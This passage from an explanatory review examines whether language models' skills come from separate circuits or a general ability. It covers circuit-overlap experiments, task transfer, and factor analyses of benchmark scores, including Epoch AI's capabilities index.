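They then tested each circuit on the other tasks. They ran the model on a problem, but every connection outside the circuit carried the activity it would have had on a paired problem with a different answer. Let $M$ be the model's preference for the correct answer when it runs normally, $M'$ its preference for that same answer on the paired problem, and $M_C$ its preference with only circuit $C$ working normally. The share of the behaviour that the circuit recovers is the average over all problems of

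$$F=\frac{M_C-M'}{M-M'}.$$

Suppose the preference is 6 normally and −4 on the paired problem. If it is 1 with only the circuit working normally, the circuit recovers (1 + 4) ÷ (6 + 4) = 50%. These are the percentages for Qwen3-8B:

| Circuit | Sums in digits | Sums in words | Subject–verb agreement | Choosing "he" or "she" | Naming a category |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums in digits | 60 | 53 | −1 | 1 | 7 |
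| Sums in words | 61 | 57 | −1 | 3 | 7 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 24 | 23 | 113 | 48 | 25 |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 23 | 25 | 22 | 101 | 53 |
| Naming a category | 29 | 26 | 7 | 8 | 94 |

(A figure above 100 means that the preference for the correct answer was stronger with the circuit alone than in the whole model.)

The circuits for sums written in digits and in words worked about equally well on both tasks, so they don't depend much on the symbols used. But they recovered almost none of the model's performance on the language tasks. In one further task, the model had to find the part of an expression to calculate first. In another, it had to find the central word of the smallest phrase in a sentence. The circuit for each of these two tasks recovered less than 20% of the performance on the other. Kisako and colleagues conclude that grammar and arithmetic use largely separate circuits.

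The separation is less complete in the other direction. Language circuits recovered 23 to 29% of the arithmetic, at best nearly half as much as arithmetic's own circuit. This may be partly because the arithmetic problems were written as English sentences, such as "The answer to 2 * 1 + 3 = is", so solving them required some language processing, while the grammar tasks contained no arithmetic. But in Gemma 2, the second-smallest model, language circuits recovered less than 10%.

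The language tasks were also partly separate from one another. The circuit for naming a category, as in "roses and other flowers", recovered less than 10% of the two agreement tasks. This looks more like several skills that share some parts than a single language module.

The arithmetic circuits recovered only about 60% of the model's preference on their own tasks, so they leave out parts that matter. Kisako and colleagues used only one method of finding circuits, tested only English prompts, and measured only the first token of each answer. They warn that low overlap between circuits doesn't prove the skills are independent, because a few shared connections may account for much of the model's performance.

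### Circuits that overlap and combine

The strongest evidence for reusable parts comes from a much simpler setting. In Mondorf, Wold and Plank (2024), in *Circuit Compositions*, a transformer with 58 million weights learned only to edit sequences of symbols. These are some of the operations, applied to the sequence A B C D:

| Operation | Result |
|---|---|
| Copy | A B C D |
| Echo | A B C D D |
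| Repeat | A B C D A B C D |
| Reverse | D C B A |
| Swap | D B C A |
| Shift | B C D A |

For each operation, the researchers searched for a circuit, a small set of active components that could do the task while every other component stayed at its average activity. The copy circuit was the smallest, and much of it also appeared in the other circuits. The repeat circuit could copy with 90% accuracy, but the copy circuit could not repeat, as one would expect if repeating uses copying plus something else.

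Neither the repeat circuit nor the reverse circuit could echo alone, but together they did so with 78% accuracy. Combining circuits could also lower accuracy. The reverse circuit alone reversed sequences with up to 96% accuracy, but only 45% when combined with the swap circuit.

The circuits for reverse, swap and shift had some of the largest overlaps, at 36 to 42%, but performed relatively poorly on one another's tasks. Some of the smaller overlaps may be little larger than chance would produce. The largest circuit kept 39% of the activations, and two random sets of that size would have an overlap of about 24%.

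This model trained only on ten related operations and their combinations, so sharing parts was an obvious solution. The experiment shows that a transformer can reuse parts of one skill in another, but it doesn't show how often a model trained on ordinary text does so.

Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025), in *K-MSHC*, looked for shared attention heads in a Gemma model with 9 billion weights. The model read correct and incorrect sentences, sums and word problems. The researchers removed groups of heads and tested whether a simple classifier could still use the model's final internal representation to tell correct examples from incorrect ones. They ran the search 20 times and counted how often it selected each head.

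The heads for grammar and arithmetic overlapped by about 20% when the selection included many of the less important heads. With a stricter selection, the overlap fell to about 9%, slightly less than the overlap between arithmetic and word problems. The most important heads for each task were almost entirely different, even for arithmetic and word problems, which both require sums.

Part of this separation may come from the search itself, which did not always find the same heads for the same task. If two sets of searches on arithmetic overlapped by only 30%, for example, a 20% overlap between arithmetic and grammar would be high. Chowdhary and colleagues don't report this same-task overlap. Their conclusion that the model has specialised circuits with some reusable parts seems reasonable, but the amount of reuse remains uncertain.

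### From separate neurons to separate skills

*Configurable Foundation Models* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) names independence, specificity and composability as the core characteristics of modularity. Han and colleagues provide good evidence of specificity by showing that some neurons matter much more for one domain than for others. Mondorf and colleagues show that circuits in a small model can be combined. The patchwork hypothesis depends on independence, for which the evidence is weaker.

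The results from Han and colleagues depend heavily on how many neurons they count. In the table below, the overlaps are averages across all six models and the losses are for Qwen2.5-32B. The chance figures are the overlap between two random sets of the same size.

| Neurons counted per task | Overlap within / across domains | Overlap by chance | Points lost within / across domains |
|---|---|---|---|
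| Top 0.05% | 12.8% / 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 / 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% / 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 / 2.0 |
| Top 1% | 9.8% / 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 / 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% / 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 / 16.6 |

Among the top 5% of neurons, overlap across domains is almost three quarters of the overlap within a domain. Disabling those neurons lowers scores in other domains by nearly 17 points. Han and colleagues explain that the wider selection includes weaker and less specialised neurons, which dilute the difference. But a general ability, if one exists, may depend on such neurons, each contributing a little to many tasks.

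Even the 3.0% overlap between domains in the main analysis is about 60 times what chance would give. The true ratio is probably lower, because the important neurons for all four domains are mostly in the middle and later layers, which makes accidental overlap more likely, but the domains are clearly not independent. Disabling a random 5% of neurons in the same layers would help show how much of the 17-point loss comes from damaging shared skills and how much from damaging the network in general.

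Attribution patching can also miss shared parts of the network. Neuron B in the earlier table affects the answer but scores zero because it is equally active for both sums. A mechanism that recognises the type of problem or tracks which step comes next could also score zero for this reason, even though both versions need it.

Han and colleagues also left out attention. They studied only neurons in the layers that process each position separately, and only at the last token before the answer. Attention heads let a model use information from earlier in a text, and this ability probably transfers to language even from data without words. The same heads could retrieve the numbers in a sum and the premises of an argument, then pass them to different neurons. Training on sums might improve those heads and so help with arguments, even if the two tasks shared none of their top neurons.

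Separate parts of a network may also have developed from the same earlier part. A model might first learn a general method for comparing two things, then develop separate versions for numbers and emotions. The two skills would look separate in the finished model, even though learning one had helped with the other. Researchers would have to measure overlap repeatedly during pretraining to detect this.

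A network can also have both specialised parts and a general coordinator. The human brain seems to, since its multiple-demand network responds to many kinds of difficult task. Han and colleagues treat formal reasoning as one domain among four, but in people it depends on this general network. If the models' formal reasoning neurons had a similar role, disabling them should lower scores in other domains by an unusual amount. It lowered them by 3.0 points, less than the 4.1-point drop from disabling physical reasoning neurons. So these neurons show no sign of being a coordinator, though there could be one in the attention heads or among neurons like B.

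### Does overlap predict transfer?

Shared parts don't guarantee positive transfer either. If two tasks use the same neurons in compatible ways, training on one should help the other, but if they need those neurons to do different things, it should harm the other. Han and colleagues found that arithmetic and code share many neurons, while Yang, Liu and colleagues found that training on mathematics and training on code writing push a model's weights in conflicting directions. The two studies used different models and different code tasks (predicting what a program prints and writing a program). But their results are compatible, because overlap shows only that two tasks use the same neurons, not whether they need the same changes to them.

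Even when two skills use separate neurons, training a model on one can still harm the other. In experiments by Huan and colleagues, training a model to imitate solutions to mathematics problems made it much worse at following instructions. Fine-tuning changes weights throughout the network, including in parts that matter little for mathematics.

A test of whether overlap between circuits predicts measured transfer would connect the two kinds of evidence. Yusheng Su and colleagues came close in *On Transferability of Prompt Tuning for Natural Language Processing* (2022). They trained soft prompts, sets of numbers placed before a model's input to make it perform a task. They reported that the more two tasks' prompts activated the same neurons, the better a prompt for one task tended to work on the other. But the model's weights stayed fixed, so the result doesn't show that training a model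 on one task improves its performance on another through the neurons they share.

Researchers could run a fuller test with the 46 tasks from Han and colleagues. They could measure the overlaps between tasks in one model, fine-tune a separate copy on each task, and test every copy on the other 45. That would give 2,070 measurements of transfer to compare with the overlaps. They would need to adjust for similar wording and answer formats, which could increase both overlap and transfer.

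Neuron overlap alone could not predict all of the results, because it is the same for both tasks in a pair, while transfer often depends on which task is trained first. Disabling one task's neurons and measuring the effect on the other task might predict transfer better, since that effect can differ by direction. Researchers should also predict the size of the change separately from whether it is a gain or a loss, since shared neurons could cause either.

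If a model's ability is a collection of separate skills, training on one of the four domains should do little to improve the others. If training on arithmetic improved social reasoning as much as it improved code, even though arithmetic and social reasoning share few of their most specialised neurons, those neurons would be a poor guide to how general the model's ability is.

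## Do correlated test scores show a single general ability?

In 1904, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests look different. He inferred that a single general intelligence, which he called *g*, contributes to performance on all of them. Later researchers found the same pattern in many cultures, and in dogs and orangutans. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) puts the average correlation between people's scores on different tests at about 0.45 to 0.50. A general factor, the single dimension that best summarises all the scores, typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation.

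Researchers give language models far more tests than they give people, so they can look for the same pattern in the models' scores. But a general factor is only a statistical summary, and several causes can produce one.

### Three ways to get the same correlation

In Spearman's account, a person's score on test $i$, measured in standard deviations from the average, is

$$x_i=\lambda_i\,g+e_i,$$

where $\lambda_i$, the test's loading, says how strongly the test depends on $g$, and $e_i$ covers everything specific to that test. The correlation between two tests is then the product of their loadings. If every test has a loading of 0.7, every pair has a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, and $g$ accounts for 49% of the variation in each test.

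Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reviews several theories that accept these correlations but don't attribute them to one underlying ability. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson proposed that each test draws on a sample of many small abilities, and that scores correlate because the samples overlap. Suppose there are 100 unrelated abilities, all equally important, and a person's score on a test is the sum of the abilities it uses. If tests A and B use $n_A$ and $n_B$ abilities and share $n_{AB}$ of them, their correlation is

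$$r=\frac{n_{AB}}{\sqrt{n_A\,n_B}}.$$

If each test draws on 50 of 100 abilities at random, any two tests will share about 25, which gives a correlation of about 25 ÷ 50 = 0.5. The scores will therefore show a general factor much like the one in people, even though there is no general ability. With ten tests, the chance that all of them use a particular ability is one in 1,024, so probably none of the 100 abilities contributes to every test.

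In the mutualism model, proposed by van der Maas and colleagues in 2006, abilities help each other grow. Reading teaches a child new words, for example, and a larger vocabulary makes reading easier. In a simplified version with two abilities, each one ends up at its own natural level, $K$, plus a fraction $m$ of the other:

$$x_1=K_1+m\,x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad x_2=K_2+m\,x_1.$$

If the natural levels are unrelated and vary equally, the correlation between the final abilities is $2m/(1+m^2)$. With $m=0.27$, it is again 0.5.

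The three theories can predict the same correlation, so a table of test scores can't show which is correct. They differ in the effects of practice they predict. Under Spearman's theory, practice on one test helps with another only if it raises $g$. Under Thomson's, it helps to the extent that it strengthens abilities both tests use, much as in Thorndike and Woodworth's theory of identical elements. Under mutualism, strengthening one ability makes another grow too, so transfer causes the correlation.

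### A stronger general factor than in people

Ilić and Gignac analysed the scores of 591 language models on 12 tests of common sense, reading, mathematics and knowledge. Every correlation between tests was positive, with an average of 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 66% of the variation. They had also expected to find four narrower abilities, but a statistical model with all four didn't fit the scores. They found only one smaller factor, which combined knowledge and reading.

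The general factor may be stronger in models than in people partly because the models' tests were more alike. All 12 used text, and nine drew their questions from the same collection, MMLU. The tests were also more reliable than human ones, in part because a model can answer thousands of questions without getting tired. The average correlation among the six tests with 52 questions or fewer was 0.63, still higher than in people.

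Tests on the same subject did not always correlate most strongly with each other. The lowest correlation, 0.35, was between two sets of elementary mathematics questions. Both sets correlated more strongly with European history, at 0.62 and 0.51. Half the models scored about 31% or less on each mathematics set, not far above the 25% expected from guessing, so luck probably weakened the correlation between the two sets. Skill in arithmetic probably doesn't depend on history, so the history test may have correlated better because it was better at separating strong models from weak ones.

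*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) found an even stronger general factor in the scores of 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. This factor accounted for 75% of the variation, and every benchmark had a loading on it above 0.76.

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) reached a different conclusion in an earlier study, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, prediction of ordinary text, and reasoning. These accounted for 33%, 31% and 17% of the variation. With so few models, the fit was poor, scoring 0.70 on one standard measure where the minimum acceptable value is usually 0.90.

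This result conflicts less with the later ones than it seems to. The tasks still had an average correlation of 0.56, and the three factors correlated at 0.22 to 0.51, which could reflect a general ability underlying all three. Burnell and colleagues also included four tests of how well a model predicts text, which the later studies did not. Models trained to follow instructions tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50), so these two kinds of test were bound to separate somewhat.

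### Did the general factor shrink?

Krakauer asks whether the general factor changed as developers released new kinds of model. The data cover 39 models, from GPT-2 in 2019 to models of late 2025, and 14 benchmarks, but 58% of the scores are missing. For the 19 models with scores on all of five main benchmarks, the general factor accounted for 90% of the variation. Krakauer then divided the models by release date and analysed each period separately, using four benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming:

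| Period | Models | Variation due to general factor |
|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer concludes that the general factor rose while all developers were building larger models in much the same way, and fell when they began to specialise, for instance in long reasoning or tool use.

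The last figure is almost uninformative because it comes from only four models. Krakauer shuffled the scores on each benchmark among the models to see what chance alone could produce. With the seven models of the third period, a factor of 64% or more appeared in about one shuffle in 20, and it would appear more often with only four models.

When all five main benchmarks are compared, with seven models in each period, the figure falls from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third. This comparison is better evidence, but there is no test of whether the fall is larger than chance would produce. The average score also rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods. As models approach the top of a benchmark, their scores bunch together, which lowers correlations even if the underlying abilities are as closely related as before. No second factor was statistically significant in any period with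 enough models to test.

Some of the paper's counts are inconsistent. It reports that all 28 correlations among six benchmarks are positive, but six benchmarks form only 15 pairs. Eight benchmarks form 28, so the figure evidently belongs to a list of eight in the same paragraph. This doesn't affect the conclusion, because the 15 correlations are positive too, though one is only 0.04. The paper's opening summary also describes a fall from 90% to 77% "by 2024", but the 90% is for all 19 models, whatever their date, so the two figures don't measure a change over time.

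Krakauer also removed the general factor from the scores and correlated what was left. Seven of the ten correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. Krakauer interprets this as a trade-off between specialised abilities, but with five benchmarks, arithmetic alone makes the average about −1/4. All the benchmarks load about equally on the general factor, so removing it leaves remainders that add up to roughly zero for each model, and a model that is above its own average on one benchmark has to be below it on another. The individual pairs are more informative. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate-level science (0.59), and school-level word problems with programming (0.53).

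### Larger models score higher on everything

The main objection to inferring a general ability from these correlations is that models differ greatly in size and in how much text they train on. Larger models trained on more text will score higher on every test even if training in one domain never helps with another.

Imagine three models that each train on equal amounts of mathematics, law and medicine. In this example there is no transfer at all. Each doubling of the text in a domain adds a fixed number of points in that domain and nothing elsewhere:

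| Model | Tokens per domain | Mathematics | Law | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 10 billion | 40% | 30% | 55% |
| Medium | 20 billion | 50% | 45% | 60% |
| Large | 40 billion | 60% | 60% | 65% |

Every correlation is exactly 1, and one general factor accounts for all the variation. But the large model would still have scored 60% in law and 65% in medicine if the developers had left mathematics out of its training.

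Test scores can also be negatively correlated when skills do transfer. Suppose three models each train on 100 billion tokens, divided between mathematics and law. Each billion tokens adds 0.6 percentage points in its own subject and 0.2 in the other, so transfer is positive in both directions. A model trained on 80 billion tokens of mathematics and 20 billion of law scores 52% in mathematics and 28% in law. One trained on 50 billion of each scores 40% in both, and one trained on 20 billion of mathematics and 80 billion of law scores 28% in mathematics and 52% in law. The correlation between mathematics and law scores across the three models is −1.

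In both examples, the correlation reflects how the developers varied the training data. Real models differ far more in how much training they get than in how it is divided among domains, so their scores should correlate positively. Release date has a similar effect, because newer models usually have more training and better methods. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. The figure was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories (one passage of the analysis reverses these two figures). Epoch AI warns that models released years apart will rank in the same order on almost any benchmark.

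Researchers have tried to remove these common causes. Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, used the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks, ranging from evaluating logical formulas to recognising sarcasm. For each task, Kearns fitted a curve that predicts a model's score from its number of weights, subtracted the prediction, and correlated what was left. The average correlation fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Krakauer similarly removed the trend over release dates, which lowered the average correlation on the five main benchmarks from 0.82 to 0.71 and the general factor from 90% to 77%.

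Size and release date account for part of the pattern, but probably not all of it. The remaining correlations could still have common causes other than a general ability. Two models with 7 billion weights may have trained on very different amounts of text, and two models released in the same month may have had very different budgets. Many open models are slightly altered copies of the same base model, which gives them similar strengths and weaknesses. Ilić and Gignac reduced 3,862 models to 591 largely for this reason, while Kearns dropped only models with incomplete results. A better control would include the amount and quality of each model's training data, but few developers disclose them.

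The number of factors also depends on how researchers treat the scores. In the raw data, Kearns found one dominant factor that accounted for 72% of the variation the tasks shared, and argued that it mostly reflected model size. A revised analysis found three factors instead, with 41%, 36% and 14%. It included the number of weights and also put the scores on a scale where a point counts for more near the top of the range. If we ignore guessing, a rise from 90 to 95% counts for nearly four times as much on this scale as a rise from 50 to 55%. When Kearns changed only the scale, the result was almost the same, at 41%, 37% and 14%. The dominant factor therefore disappeared because of the new scale, not because the analysis included model size.

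### What correlations can say about transfer

Correlations are useful for prediction. If a new model does well on nine benchmarks, it will probably do well on a tenth, provided its developers trained it in the usual way. Correlations can also show that two benchmarks give nearly the same information, so running both wastes money.

Correlated test scores can't show what would happen if a developer changed the training in one domain. Models that are better at mathematics also tend to be better at following instructions. Yet when Huan and colleagues trained a model to imitate mathematics solutions, it improved at mathematics and got much worse at following instructions. A forecaster relying on the correlation between models would have expected it to improve at both.

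Correlations would be stronger evidence of transfer if the models had the same size and total training but different proportions of each domain. Developers would have to train such models specially, as Petty and colleagues did with code and English. But they could then measure the effect of each domain directly and would have little need for the correlations.

### One number for many benchmarks

The Epoch Capabilities Index puts the general factor to practical use. It combines scores from many benchmarks into a single number for each model, even if no two models have taken all the same tests. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) describes the method, which places the capabilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks on one scale. If $C$ is a model's capability, $D$ a benchmark's difficulty and $a$ how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability, the expected score follows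 an S-shaped curve:

$$\text{expected score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-a(C-D)}}.$$

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. With $a=0.1$, a model 10 points above that difficulty should score 73%, and a model 20 points above it should score 88%.

The index has no natural unit. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares it to IQ, where going from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in intelligence as going from 115 to 130. The index can rank models, but the size of the gaps between them depends on the assumptions behind the curve.

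Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the single number leaves out. The index predicted individual scores well, and the largest component of the data gave positive weight to all the benchmarks that mattered most. But that component explained only about half the variation, compared with 75% in the study by Haznitrama and colleagues. One likely reason is that Epoch's benchmarks were more varied, with tests of understanding videos, operating a computer and playing the factory-building game Factorio.

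A second, much smaller component was borderline statistically significant. Models that scored high on it were relatively good at doing long tasks on a computer and relatively poor at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude, and the bottom five were all OpenAI models, which explains the title. Anthropic had concentrated on programming and similar tasks, so the component probably reflects that training choice. Epoch's method may also exaggerate the component, because Epoch filled in many missing scores using the most similar cases, which may often have been models from the same developer.

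Epoch describes two worlds that could produce such data. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on every task, and developers can only raise or lower that ability. In a "contingent" world, many abilities are unrelated, but customers want all of them, so developers pay to improve each one. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch treats the Claude component as slight evidence for the contingent world, because heavy investment in programming did not make Claude models exceptional at advanced mathematics.

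Current models still have uneven strengths. In a table that OpenAI published in September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 57.2% with tools on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of expert-level questions from many subjects, while Claude Fable 5.1 scored 65.0%. Astra led on other benchmarks, so a single ability score for each model could not rank the two correctly on every test.

But reversals like this are common even with a strong general factor. If scores follow a normal distribution and two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.73, the benchmarks will rank nearly a quarter of all pairs of models in opposite orders. Reversals are more common between models of similar overall strength. One reversal is therefore weak evidence of separate abilities, and a consistent pattern across many models, such as the one Epoch found, is more informative.

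As a stronger test, Epoch suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and checking whether it correlates with the rest. Haznitrama and colleagues ran something close to this test with a visual puzzle in which the model must work out the missing picture in a grid. People scored 81% on this puzzle and about 44% on an equivalent one made of symbols, but models generally did worse with pictures than with symbols. Models' scores on the picture version had a correlation of only 0.09 with their average on standard benchmarks. A correlation that low would be a striking exception to the general factor, but the study tested only ten models on its puzzles, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7.
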